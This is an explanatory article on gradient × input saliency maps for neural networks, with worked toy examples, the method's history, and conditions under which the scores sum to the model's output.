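# Gradient saliency by projecting the input onto a model's Jacobian (gradient × input)

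## What is a saliency map, and what is the Jacobian?

A saliency map scores how much each part of a machine learning model's input mattered for one of its outputs. For an image classifier, the scores form a picture the size of the input image, which people usually view as a heatmap. For a text model, each word gets a score, and for a model of laboratory measurements, each measurement does. One way to get these scores from a trained neural network that takes little computation is to compute derivatives, which measure how much an output would change if one part of the input, such as a pixel, changed slightly. The network's Jacobian is the table of these derivatives for every output and every part of the input. Gradient × input computes the scores by multiplying the row for one output by the input, entry by entry.

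Vision scientists also use "saliency map" to mean a model of where people look in a scene, which they test against recordings of people's gaze. These models have little in common with gradient saliency beyond the name and the use of heatmaps.

When a classifier labels a chest scan "pneumonia", a doctor wants to know whether the label depends on the lungs or on a mark that the scanner left in the corner. With older statistical models, one could often tell from the formula, because the inputs were things like age and heart rate and the computation was short. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, dates the difficulty to 2012, when the neural network AlexNet beat its competitors at recognising objects in photographs. Such networks perform long computations that are hard to follow, and a single pixel means very little on its own, so any explanation has to come from extra analysis after training. One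 direct method, which Bau credits to Zeiler and Fergus, is to slide a small grey square over the image and record how far the label's score falls at each position. That takes hundreds of runs of the network for one picture. Derivatives give a number for every pixel in a single backward pass, but they measure how the score responds to small changes in a pixel rather than to covering part of the image.

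### Features, logits and the Jacobian

Here, we treat a model as a function *f* that takes *d* numbers, called input features, and returns *C* numbers. A colour photograph 224 pixels square has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 features, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A language model first turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers called an embedding, and each number in each embedding is a feature.

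The *C* outputs of a classifier are its raw scores, one per class, called logits. A final step, the softmax, exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum, which yields probabilities that add up to one. Either can serve as the output to explain, and Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, allow for both. The choice has consequences. If S_c is the logit of class *c* and P_c its probability, the derivative of the probability with respect to a feature x_i is

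∂P_c/∂x_i = P_c · (∂S_c/∂x_i − Σ_k P_k ∂S_k/∂x_i),

so every other class enters into it. Suppose that brightening some pixel leaves the logit for "dog" alone and lowers the logit for "wolf". The pixel then gets a score of zero if one differentiates the logit, and a positive score if one differentiates the probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, met the same effect when they generated images to maximise a class's output. An optimiser can raise a probability merely by pushing the rival classes down, so they worked with the logits. Someone who wants to know why the answer was "dog" and not "wolf" might reasonably prefer the probability, or the difference of the two logits.

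A partial derivative measures how fast an output changes as one feature changes while the others stay fixed. An output's gradient is the vector of its partial derivatives with respect to all *d* features. The Jacobian is the *C* × *d* matrix whose rows are the gradients of all *C* outputs, so its entry in row *c* and column *i* is ∂f_c/∂x_i. Column *i* therefore shows how every output responds to feature *i*.

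A toy model with two features and two outputs makes this concrete. Let the first output be 3*a* + 0.1*b* and the second the product *ab*. At *a* = 1 and *b* = 100 the Jacobian is:

| | derivative in *a* | derivative in *b* |
|---|---|---|
| 3*a* + 0.1*b* | 3 | 0.1 |
| *ab* | 100 | 1 |

At *a* = 2 and *b* = 50, the first row is the same and the second becomes 50 and 2. A linear output has the same gradient everywhere. A neural network is nonlinear, so its Jacobian generally changes with the input, and a map computed for one photograph may not hold for another.

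### What backpropagation computes

For a classifier with 1,000 classes and photographs of the size above, the full Jacobian has about 150 million entries. A saliency map uses only one row, and backpropagation computes one row at a time, so the full matrix never has to be written out.

Backpropagation applies the chain rule starting from the output. Take *y* = (2*a* + *b*)² at *a* = 1, *b* = 3. The forward pass computes *u* = 2*a* + *b* = 5, stores it in memory, and then computes *y* = *u*² = 25. The backward pass first computes the derivative of *y* with respect to *u*, which is 2*u* = 10. It then multiplies this by the derivatives of *u* with respect to *a* and *b*, which are 2 and 1, so the derivatives of *y* are 20 and 10. One backward pass gives both derivatives, and it would give all 150,528 for an input with that many features. If a feature affects the output through several paths,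 the backward pass adds the contributions from each path.

In general, the backward sweep computes a vector-Jacobian product. Given a vector *v* with one number for each output, it returns *v*ᵀ*J*, the sum of the Jacobian's rows weighted by those numbers. *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) notes that this takes one forward and one backward evaluation and never requires the matrix itself. If *v* has a 1 for "dog" and zeros elsewhere, the result is the dog row. If it also has a −1 for "wolf", the result is the gradient of the dog logit minus the wolf logit.

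Computing a full gradient often takes only about four to five times as much computation as evaluating the function once, however many features there are, according to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026). *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) explains that the whole Jacobian would need a separate backward sweep for each output, so the classifier above would need 1,000. Differentiating in the forward direction yields one column per sweep, so it would take 150,528 sweeps to fill in the one row that a saliency map needs. The drawback of the backward direction is its memory use, which can grow in proportion to the number of operations in the function, according to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015).

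Gradient maps are easy to produce partly because networks are trained with this same procedure, so the software already exists. During training, we differentiate the error with respect to the network's weights in order to adjust them. To make a saliency map, we keep the weights fixed and differentiate an output with respect to the input.

### Sensitivity and contribution

The linear output from the table, f = 3*a* + 0.1*b*, equals 13 at *a* = 1 and *b* = 100. Its derivatives, 3 for *a* and 0.1 for *b*, measure sensitivity, which is how much the output would move if a feature changed slightly. By that measure, *a* matters thirty times as much as *b*. Multiplying each derivative by its feature's value gives 3 for *a* and 10 for *b*. These products measure contribution, the share of the present output credited to each feature. By that measure *b* matters more, and neither ranking is wrong.

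*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments that grow over ten years into a total of 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The derivatives, 1.05 and 10, show that the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor had put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first would account for $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second for $10,000. Ancona and colleagues argue that people who ask for an explanation usually want these contributions, and that derivatives suit tasks such as building adversarial examples, which are inputs altered as little as possible to change the output drastically.

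Another reason to distrust a ranking by derivatives alone is that it depends on the units. If *b* is a length in centimetres and we record it in metres instead, its value drops from 100 to 1 and its coefficient rises from 0.1 to 10. The model's output and *b*'s contribution of 10 stay the same, but *b* now has the larger derivative. This matters less for images, where all the pixels share one scale, than for a table that mixes ages with blood pressures.

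So one might multiply each derivative by the value of its feature, which in a linear model gives exactly the contributions. Treating these products as contributions assumes that zero means the feature is absent, which is natural for a sum of money but less natural for a black pixel. In a nonlinear model, "the share of the output due to *b*" may have no obvious meaning. For example, if the output is the product *ab*, setting either factor to zero removes all of it.

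The terminology is inconsistent, which can confuse newcomers. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivities "local" attributions and contributions "global" ones. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) uses the terms the same way and recommends comparing methods only within each kind, since the two capture different things. Nielsen and colleagues instead call an explanation "global" if it covers the whole model and "local" if it covers a single prediction, so both of Ancona's kinds would be local. They also observe that the literature uses attribution, relevance, importance, contribution, sensitivity and saliency as synonyms. This makes it easy to compute a sensitivity and report it as an importance. Yasin, Hare and Marcu object to this practice in *Is Saliency Really Captured by Gradient?* (2024). In their experiments, the gradient did not necessarily find the features that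 mattered for a prediction.

### Where the maps came from

Saliency maps for neural networks go back at least to brain imaging in the 1990s. In *Visualization of neural networks using saliency maps*, Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995) trained a small network on 64 PET scans (images of brain activity) from eight people to predict how fast each person had been moving their eyes. Each scan had 34,863 active voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels. The paper defines a voxel's saliency, a term taken from earlier work on pruning unneeded weights, as the change in the network's training error when the voxel is removed. Computing this exactly would have required retraining the network once per voxel, so they estimated the change from the first two terms of a series expansion. The most salient voxels for the eye-movement task formed a cluster in the visual cortex, in line with other analyses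 of the same data. The saliency map for a second network, trained on a finger-movement task, highlighted the primary sensory-motor cortex.

Unlike the later maps, this one describes a whole training set rather than one prediction, and the network's error rather than its output. In one respect, though, it is closer to gradient × input than its successors were. The first term of the expansion is the voxel's deviation from its average over the scans, multiplied by the derivative of the error with respect to that voxel, then summed over all the scans with the sign reversed.

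*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) uses the gradient to explain a single prediction. For a two-class classifier, its "explanation vector" is the gradient of the positive class's probability at the input being explained. The sign of each entry shows whether raising that feature would raise or lower the probability, and its size shows by how much. The paper's most substantial test used 6,512 chemical compounds, each described by counts of 142 molecular substructures, and a model that predicted whether a compound causes mutations. Nine of ten substructures that chemists already knew to be harmful had mostly positive gradients across the 4,512 test compounds, and all five known to be protective had negative ones.

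Epoxides, a harmful group in most molecules, had gradients just below zero in nearly all the steroids that contained them. This matched what chemists had established years earlier, that epoxides don't have this harmful effect in steroids. A single ranking of features for the whole dataset would have hidden this exception. Sensitivity was also the right thing to measure for this task, because a drug designer wants to know which change to a molecule would make it safer. Baehrens and colleagues had rescaled every feature by its spread in the data, which reduced the problem with units. They also found that the method gives no explanation at the centre of a cluster, where the probability peaks and the gradient is zero.

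Simonyan and colleagues, who cite this work as a similar technique, applied the idea to deep image networks in 2013. Bau remarks that plotting the gradient is perhaps too simple to credit to anyone in particular, but later papers usually cite their version. They start from a linear model, S_c(I) = wᵀI + b, where I is the image as a list of pixel values, and take the magnitude of each weight as the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, so they replace it near the given image with its first-order Taylor approximation, the linear function that matches the network's value and slope at that point. The weights *w* are then the gradient of the class's logit, which is one row of the Jacobian. To get one number per pixel from three colour channels, they take the largest absolute value. For example, derivatives of 0.2, −0.9 and 0.1 for red, green and blue become a saliency of 0.9,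 and the map no longer shows that more green would have lowered the score.

Simonyan and colleagues used their saliency maps to locate objects, as evidence that the maps are informative. The network had learned from 1.2 million images with class labels but no object positions. They took the most salient 5 per cent of pixels as a sample of the object's colours and the least salient 30 per cent as a sample of the background's, then used a standard segmentation algorithm to outline the object. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, this method had an error rate of 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, whose system had trained on object positions. Large derivatives therefore tend to fall on the object, although the segmentation step also contributed to the result, and locating a dog in a photograph does not establish what led the network to label it "dog".

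In their opening step, they also measure sensitivity rather than contribution, without discussing the choice. For 3*a* + 0.1*b*, ranking inputs by the size of their weights puts *a* first whatever the values of *a* and *b*. In a deep network, the pixel values affect the gradient because they set the point where it is evaluated, but no pixel's score is multiplied by its own brightness.

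## How is the score computed from the input and the Jacobian?

Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature. For an input *x* and an output *c*, the score of feature *i* is

s_i = x_i · J_ci,

where J_ci is the Jacobian's entry in row *c* and column *i*, taken at *x*. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, give this formula with a logit as the output.

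A network small enough to work through by hand shows all the parts. It has two input features, three hidden units and two logits, A and B. Each hidden unit applies a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₃ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

A = 2h₁ + h₂, B = −h₁ + h₂ + 4h₃

At *x* = (2, 1), the inputs to the three ReLUs are 1, 3 and −1, so the hidden units are 1, 3 and 0, which makes A = 5 and B = 2. For small changes to *x*, h₃ stays at zero and the other two ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged, so A equals 2(x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) = 3x₁ − x₂, and B equals −(x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) = 2x₂. The coefficients are the rows of the Jacobian, (3, −1) for A and (0, 2) for B. Multiplying each entry by its feature's value gives scores of (6, −1) for A and (0, 2) for B. By this measure, x₁ adds 6 to A and x₂ subtracts 1. For B,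 x₁ scores zero because its effects through h₁ and h₂ cancel.

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, read the product as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. If the slope stayed constant, setting x_i to zero would lower the output by x_i · J_ci. The estimate is exact for x₂ in our network. Moving to (2, 0) raises A by 1, to 6, and lowers B by 2, to 0. Setting x₁ to zero instead switches h₁ off and h₃ on, and A falls by 4 rather than the estimated 6. Gradient × input uses the gradient at *x* and extrapolates towards zero. Sarpong and Commey call the product the first-order term of a Taylor expansion around the origin, which isn't quite right, because that term would use the gradient at the origin.

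### Scores, their sum and the projection

The scores for output *c* sum to Σ x_i J_ci, the inner product of the input with row *c* of the Jacobian. The sum is 6 − 1 = 5 for A and 0 + 2 = 2 for B. Both sums equal the logits here because the network has no bias terms (constants added inside a layer).

The inner product also equals |x| · |J_c| · cos θ, where |x| and |J_c| are the lengths of the two vectors and θ is the angle between them. Dropping a perpendicular from *x* onto the line along J_c gives the projection of *x* onto the row. Its signed length is |x| cos θ, which is negative when θ is more than 90 degrees. The sum of the scores is this signed length multiplied by the length of the row. For A, the input has length √5 ≈ 2.24, the row has length √10 ≈ 3.16, and the angle is 45 degrees, so the projection is about 1.58 long and the scores sum to 1.58 × 3.16 ≈ 5.

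| | Jacobian row | scores | sum of scores | length of row | length of projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, −1) | (6, −1) | 5 | 3.16 | 1.58 |
| B | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Gradient × input multiplies each input feature by its gradient. For the input (2, 1) and A's row (3, −1), the scores are (6, −1). Their sum is the inner product, 5, which no longer shows how much each feature contributed. People sometimes describe this method as projecting the input onto the Jacobian, which can mislead because the scores point in a different direction from the vector projection. The projection of (2, 1) onto A's row is (1.5, −0.5), or half the row, so its heatmap would look the same as the raw gradient map.

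Some changes to the model also affect the projection differently from the scores and their sum. If we double both weights in the formula for A, the scores become (12, −2) and their sum 10, but the projection stays at 1.58 because the row's length doubles too. If we instead double the input to (4, 2), the same hidden units stay on, so the row doesn't change, and the scores, the sum and the projection all double. Now suppose the original network has a third feature with value zero and a derivative of 4 for A. Its score is zero, so the sum stays at 5, but the row becomes (3, −1, 4), with length 5.10, and the projection falls to 0.98.

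In *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) point out this last effect for pictures of handwritten digits, where large regions are exactly zero. The gradient in those regions doesn't affect the inner product, but it does affect the gradient's length, which we divide by. They call the absolute value of the projection's length the "alignment" and use it to measure how much an image resembles its own raw gradient map. If the image has length one and both it and the gradient average to zero, alignment equals the absolute correlation between them. Alignment interests them because in a linear two-class model without a bias it is also the distance to the nearest input that changes the answer. For a saliency map, though, we need the separate terms of the inner product, not a single number for the whole image.

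### The algorithm and its cost

In practice, the software computes the row of the Jacobian by backpropagation, then multiplies it by the input to get the score. Nobody works out the local formula for A as we did above.

1. Run the model forward on *x* and store the intermediate values. In the example these include which ReLUs are on (h₁ and h₂) and which is off (h₃).
2. Choose an output and encode the choice as a vector *v* over the outputs. For A this is (1, 0).
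3. Run one backward pass to get the vector-Jacobian product *v*ᵀ*J*. The derivatives of A with respect to the hidden units are 2, 1 and 0. The units that are on pass them back unchanged. Following the weights back to the inputs gives 2·1 + 1·1 = 3 for x₁ and 2·(−1) + 1·1 = −1 for x₂.
4. Multiply each derivative by the value of its feature: 3 × 2 = 6 and −1 × 1 = −1.
5. If several features make up one pixel or one word, combine their scores into one.

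For B, the backward pass starts from −1, 1 and 4. The 4 is multiplied by zero because h₃ is off, and a ReLU's derivative is zero when it is off. The −1 and 1 give gradients of −1 + 1 = 0 for x₁ and 1 + 1 = 2 for x₂.

Steps 1 and 3 account for almost all the computation. According to the documentation of JAX, a Python library for computing derivatives, a vector-Jacobian product, including the forward run, takes about three times as much arithmetic as evaluating the function, somewhat less than the four to five times quoted earlier. Step 4 adds one multiplication per feature, or 150,528 for the photograph in the previous section, which is negligible compared with the arithmetic in a deep network. The memory needed for the stored values from step 1 depends on the software, as *Gradients without Backpropagation* notes, because some systems use checkpointing, which stores fewer values and recomputes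 the rest during the backward pass.

Backward passes for different classes can share one forward pass and run as a batch. In a timing example in the JAX documentation, 128 vector-Jacobian products took 70.5 milliseconds one after another and 3.46 milliseconds as a batch. The model is tiny, so the speedup may not hold for a large network.

Step 2 is easy to get wrong. If *v* is all ones, as in a JAX example that imitates an older TensorFlow function, the backward pass returns the sum of all the rows. In our network, that sum is (3, 1) and the scores are (6, 1). These scores are correct for A + B, but hardly anyone would want to explain that output. They also make x₂ appear to count in favour.

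A forward-mode pass takes a direction *u* in the input space and returns *Ju*, the rate at which each output changes as the input moves in that direction. If *u* is the input itself, (2, 1), the quantities inside the three ReLUs change at rates 1, 3 and −1. The third unit is off, so its rate becomes zero, and the outputs change at rates 2·1 + 3 = 5 and −1 + 3 = 2. These two rates are the sums of the scores for A and for B. On a classifier with 1,000 classes, a single forward-mode pass gives the sum for every class, while backpropagation would need 1,000 passes. According to the JAX documentation, a forward-mode pass takes about three times as much computation as evaluating the model, and its memory use doesn't grow with depth.

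However, that pass does not give the split among features, so it can't produce a heatmap. We can recover part of the split by keeping one feature in *u* and setting the others to zero. With *u* = (2, 0), the result is (6, 0), so x₁ scores 6 for A and 0 for B. If *u* keeps one patch of a photograph and is zero elsewhere, the pass returns the patch's total score for every class. This is useful for finding which of many classes a region supports.

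### Which output to differentiate

The previous section gave the derivative of a probability, which depends on every rival class. In our network, the softmax turns logits of 5 and 2 into probabilities of 0.953 for A and 0.047 for B. Each choice of output below gives different scores for the same input and answer, A.

| output | derivatives | scores |
|---|---|---|
| logit A | (3, −1) | (6, −1) |
| A minus B | (3, −3) | (6, −3) |
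| probability of A | (0.136, −0.136) | (0.271, −0.136) |
| log-probability of A | (0.142, −0.142) | (0.285, −0.142) |

x₂ has a sixth of the weight of x₁ in the logit row but half in the other three rows, because raising x₂ also raises B.

The probability P_c and its logarithm give the same heatmap once we rescale the colours, whatever the number of classes. The derivative of log P_c is the derivative of P_c divided by P_c, so every score for a given input is divided by the same number. That number varies between inputs, so the choice matters when we compare the sizes of scores across inputs or average them over a dataset. With only two classes, both heatmaps also match the one for A minus B.

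Scores for the probability shrink as the model becomes more confident. At the input (4, 2) the logits are 10 and 4. The scores for logit A double to (12, −2), but the scores for the probability drop to about (0.030, −0.015), roughly a ninth of their earlier size, because the probability is already 0.998 and its gradient is close to zero. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore recommend using the values before the softmax. They also subtract from each class's weights the average over all classes, so that a feature which raises every logit equally, and so has no effect on the probabilities, scores zero. At the earlier input, this centring changes the scores for A to (3, −1.5), half of those for A minus B, and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

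Some studies differentiate the training loss. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) computes scores both for the top class's output and for the loss on the correct label. The usual loss is minus the log-probability of that label, so its scores are the last row of the table with the signs reversed, and they also shrink as the network grows more confident. *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas, 2014) differentiates the loss on a deliberately wrong label, made by inverting the network's own prediction. If we take the inverted label to be the other class, B, the scores in our network are 0.953 × (6, −3), or about (5.72, −2.86). The factor 0.953 is the probability of the predicted class, which approaches 1 as confidence grows, so the scores don't shrink and are nearly the same as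 those from the difference of the logits.

### Signs, zeros and colour channels

The sign of a derivative shows which way to change a feature to raise the output, while the sign of a gradient × input score shows whether the feature's present value raises or lowers the output compared with a value of zero. The two signs differ when the feature's value is negative. Many models receive inputs with the average subtracted, so a dark pixel has a negative value. A dark pixel with value −1.2 and derivative −0.5 scores +0.6, so its darkness counts as evidence for the class, and brightening it would lower the output.

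Taking absolute values discards the sign of each score, and the scores may then no longer add up to the output. For example, scores of 6 and −1 add up to an output of 5, but their absolute values add up to 7. Shrikumar and colleagues keep the signs in their calculation but show only the positive scores in their image maps. A pixel that strongly opposes the label therefore looks the same as one that has no effect.

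Shifting a feature's zero changes its score, even though rescaling the feature does not, as the example of centimetres and metres showed. Suppose a model's output rises by 0.5 for each degree of temperature. A temperature of 20 °C then scores 10. Recorded as 293 kelvin, the same temperature scores 146.5, even if we adjust a constant in the model to keep its predictions identical. Etmann and colleagues similarly warn that alignment changes with the colour space, shifts and normalisation of the image. For images, *Not Just A Black Box* uses as its reference an input that is all zeros after preprocessing. If the preprocessing subtracts an average colour, zero represents that colour, not black. Two people can therefore get different maps from the same formula on equivalent models, so it is worth reporting how the input was scaled and centred.

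A colour pixel has one score per channel, and these three scores must be combined into one to draw a heatmap. In the earlier example, the derivatives for red, green and blue were 0.2, −0.9 and 0.1. If the channel values are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the products are 0.16, −0.45 and 0.01. Shrikumar and colleagues sum over the channels, which gives −0.28. Taking the largest absolute value, as Simonyan and colleagues did with raw derivatives, gives 0.45, and the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares) gives 0.48. Only the sum keeps the sign and preserves the total over the image. However, it also lets channels cancel, so a pixel whose red and green scores are large and opposite can have a combined score near zero.

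### Scores for words and DNA letters

A word, unlike a pixel, has no brightness to multiply the gradient by. Denil and colleagues handle this by differentiating through the model's embedding lookup. We can write a word as a one-hot vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 at the word's index and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying the model's embedding matrix, which has one embedding per column, by this vector gives the word's embedding. Ordinary backpropagation stops at the embedding and returns a gradient with one entry per coordinate. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to the 1 in the one-hot vector is the dot product of that gradient with the word's embedding.

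In a one-hot input vector, the entry for the word that is present is 1, so its gradient × input score equals the derivative with respect to that entry. Every other word in the vocabulary scores zero because its entry is 0. The dot product of the word's embedding and the gradient with respect to that embedding gives the same score, so it doesn't matter whether we treat the model's input as a one-hot vector or an embedding.

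DNA models often take one-hot inputs, with four numbers per position, one each for A, C, G and T. Shrikumar and colleagues note that gradient × input then gives the gradient for the letter that is present. They also note that models with identical predictions can produce different scores. For example, suppose a linear model gives G a weight of 3 at some position and each other letter a weight of 1. Subtracting the mean weight, 1.5, from all four weights and adding 1.5 to the model's constant term leaves every prediction unchanged, because exactly one letter is present at each position. But the score of a G drops from 3 to 1.5, and the score of any other letter drops from 1 to −0.5. Shrikumar and colleagues advise centring the weights this way for their own method, DeepLIFT, so that an input of zeros represents the average of the four letters, and the same arithmetic applies to gradient ×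 input.

Some language-model researchers replace the dot product with a norm. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, multiply the embedding and its gradient coordinate by coordinate and take the Euclidean norm of the result. Zaman and Belinkov compute both this norm and the mean of the products. The mean is the dot product divided by the number of coordinates, which is the same for every token, so it ranks tokens exactly as the dot product does.

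The dot product and the norm of the elementwise products can rank tokens in opposite orders. For example, a token with the embedding (3, 1) and the gradient (1, −3) has elementwise products of 3 and −3. Their sum, the dot product, is 0, and their norm is √18 ≈ 4.24. A second token with products of 1 and 1 has a higher dot product, 2, but a lower norm, √2 ≈ 1.41.

In the example, the gradient is perpendicular to the embedding, so making the embedding slightly longer or shorter has no effect on the output, to first order, and the dot product of zero correctly reflects this. The output does respond if the embedding moves in other directions. The norm of the products captures some of that response, but the amount depends on the axes. If we rotate the embedding space so that the embedding lies along the first axis, the embedding becomes (3.16, 0) and the gradient becomes (0, −3.16). Both products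 are now zero, so the norm drops from 4.24 to 0, while the dot product stays at 0. The norm changes this way even if the model undoes the rotation in its next step and so computes exactly the same function as before. The original norm of 4.24 is therefore not clear evidence that the dot product hid the token's importance by cancellation.

The norm is also never negative, so it cannot mark a word as evidence against the output, and the sum of the norms has no particular meaning. These are theoretical reasons to prefer the dot product. Whether it also does better on trained language models depends on the test.

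### Projecting the Jacobian onto an output direction

Projecting the input onto the Jacobian is different from computing the vector-Jacobian product *v*ᵀ*J*, which we might call a projection of the Jacobian onto an output direction, *v*. The input's values are not factors in this product. Gradient × input computes the product in step 3 of the algorithm, then multiplies it by the input in step 4.

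Some methods stop before step 4. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) scores each input token of a language model by the length of *v*ᵀ*J*_t. Here *J*_t is the Jacobian of the model's final hidden state with respect to the embedding of token *t*, and *v* can be the direction that raises the logit of a particular next word. The final hidden state is the list of numbers from which the model computes its logits. Computing the full Jacobian would take one backward pass per coordinate of that state, but computing *v*ᵀ*J*_t for all tokens takes only one pass. To first order, the length of *v*ᵀ*J*_t gives the largest shift along *v* that a change of fixed size in the token's embedding can cause, so the score measures sensitivity.

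If we treat the two features of our example as one token's embedding, this score for A is the length of (3, −1), or 3.16. Doubling the input to (4, 2) doubles the gradient × input scores but leaves this score at 3.16. The input affects this score only by determining which hidden units are on.

### Who introduced the product

Researchers cite different sources for gradient × input. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) credits Denil and colleagues, Modarressi and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Kindermans and others, and Zaman and Belinkov cite a 2017 paper by Shrikumar and others. Mørch and colleagues had already used a product of this kind in their 1995 brain-imaging maps.

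Denil and colleagues have a good claim to having introduced this computation for text. They wanted the gradient with respect to a word, and applying the chain rule gave them the gradient × input product. They did not present it as a correction to the gradient. They took its absolute value and justified it as a measure of sensitivity, because a word with a large derivative needs little change to affect the score.

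They wanted to pick out the sentences that carry the opinion in a film review. They trained a network on reviews labelled positive or negative, which first combines words into sentence embeddings and then combines these into an embedding of the whole review. The score of a sentence is the dot product of its embedding with the gradient with respect to that embedding. To test the selection, they trained a separate, simple word-based classifier on full reviews. It classified 83.04 per cent of reviews correctly when given the full text, and 82.84 per cent when given only the top-scoring fifth of the sentences. Its accuracy was 73.20 per cent with a random fifth and 79.70 per cent with a fifth chosen by a simpler method based on word embeddings. The chosen sentences clearly carried the sentiment, but because a different model did the classifying, the result is only indirect evidence about what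 the network itself relied on.

Shrikumar and colleagues wrote the product as "gradient*input", defined it for any kind of input, and applied it to images and DNA. They compared it with DeepLIFT, the method they were proposing, and showed that an older method, layer-wise relevance propagation, reduces to it under certain conditions. They say that multiplying by the input substantially improves saliency maps. For images, their evidence is a side-by-side comparison of maps from a network trained on 64×64-pixel pictures in 200 classes. They didn't measure how much better the products are than the raw gradients. Multiplying by the image also copies some of its outlines into the map, so the map can look sharper without explaining the network's decision any better.

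## When do the scores add up to the model's output?

In the small network of the previous section, the scores summed to 5 for A and 2 for B, which are exactly the two logits. Scores that sum to the output in this way satisfy completeness. Another version of completeness requires the scores to sum to the difference between the output and its value at a baseline. Gradient × input satisfies the first version in any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs and whose layers have no biases (added constants). This is not guaranteed if the network has biases or uses any of three operations found in nearly every layer of large language models.

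### Networks without biases

A ReLU multiplies a positive number by 1 and a negative number by 0. At a given input, we can therefore replace a whole layer of ReLUs with a diagonal matrix *D* of ones and zeros. Let W₁ hold the weights from the features to the hidden units and W₂ the weights from the hidden units to the logits. The network then computes

f(x) = W₂ D W₁ x.

At (2, 1), h₁ and h₂ are on and h₃ is off, so *D* has 1, 1 and 0 on its diagonal. The product W₂DW₁ has rows (3, −1) and (0, 2), which we already know are the rows of the Jacobian.

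If no ReLU receives exactly zero, a small enough change to *x* switches no unit on or off, so *D* stays the same. Near *x*, the network is therefore a linear function with the matrix W₂DW₁. The Jacobian of a linear function is its matrix, so J(x) = W₂DW₁ and f(x) = J(x)x, which is why the scores add up to the output. The same argument holds for deeper networks, which have more factors in the product. The network is still nonlinear overall, because a larger change to *x* can change *D*.

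When a ReLU receives exactly zero, the derivative may not exist. Software usually handles this by setting the ReLU's slope to zero at that point. The sum is correct whatever slope we choose, because any slope times zero is zero, but the individual scores depend on the choice. At the input (1, 1), both h₁ and h₃ receive zero, and A = 2. A slope of zero for both gives scores of (1, 1) for A, while a slope of one for h₁ gives (3, −1).

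A second proof uses only the way the network scales. If we multiply *x* by a positive number *k*, the inputs to the first ReLUs are also multiplied by *k* and keep their signs, so the ReLUs' outputs are multiplied by *k* too. The same happens in every later layer, so f(kx) = k·f(x). Now differentiate both sides with respect to *k*. The right side gives f(x), and by the chain rule the left side gives Σ x_i ∂f/∂x_i, with the derivatives taken at *kx*. Setting *k* = 1 gives

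Σ x_i ∂f/∂x_i = f(x).

This is a case of Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) proves the result in essentially this way.

The theorem also covers functions that scale differently. If f(kx) = kᵖ·f(x), the function is homogeneous of degree *p*, and its scores sum to *p* times the output. The product *ab* has degree 2. At *a* = 1 and *b* = 100 it equals 100, but each factor scores 100, so the scores sum to 200. A function that depends only on the direction of its input has degree 0, so its scores sum to zero.

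Since the second proof relies only on scaling, it applies to more than ReLUs. Max pooling, average pooling and leaky ReLUs (which give negative numbers a small slope instead of zero) all have degree 1. *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2019) points out that skip connections, which add or append an earlier layer's values to a later one's, preserve the scaling too. The difference between two logits also has degree 1, but a softmax probability doesn't. At (2, 1), the scores for the probability of A sum to about 0.14, although the probability is 0.953.

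The scaling property limits what a network without biases can compute. Doubling every pixel value must double every logit, and an input of zeros gives every class the same probability. The result also holds only for the numbers the network receives. If preprocessing subtracts an average colour, the subtraction acts as a bias, and the scores of the original pixels generally don't sum to the logit.

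### Filters in bias-free denoisers

Mohan and colleagues removed the biases from denoisers, which are networks that clean up noisy photographs. A denoiser's output is the same size as its input, so its Jacobian is square. Each row contains the weights the network applies to the noisy pixels to compute one clean pixel. For example, if three noisy pixels have values of 100, 110 and 90, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the clean pixel is 50 + 33 + 18 = 101. These three products are the gradient × input scores for that pixel.

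They removed the biases mainly because standard denoisers fail on noise levels outside their training range. They trained two versions of each of four existing architectures on 400 photographs, one with biases and one with every additive constant removed. In one example, both versions of a network trained on noise with a standard deviation of at most 10, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and were then tested on an image with noise of 90. The ordinary network performed poorly, while the bias-free one did about as well as the best denoisers of the time. Within the training range, removing the biases did not hurt performance.

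Each row of the Jacobian in the bias-free networks can also be read as a filter. In the examples that Mohan and colleagues plot, the weights in each row sum to one, though some are negative, so each denoised pixel is a kind of local average. The average covers a wide neighbourhood in uniform areas, but near an edge it mostly uses pixels from the same side, which keeps the edge sharp. The averages widen as noise increases. The Wiener filter, a classical method, also averages over larger areas when there is more noise, but it uses the same weights everywhere.

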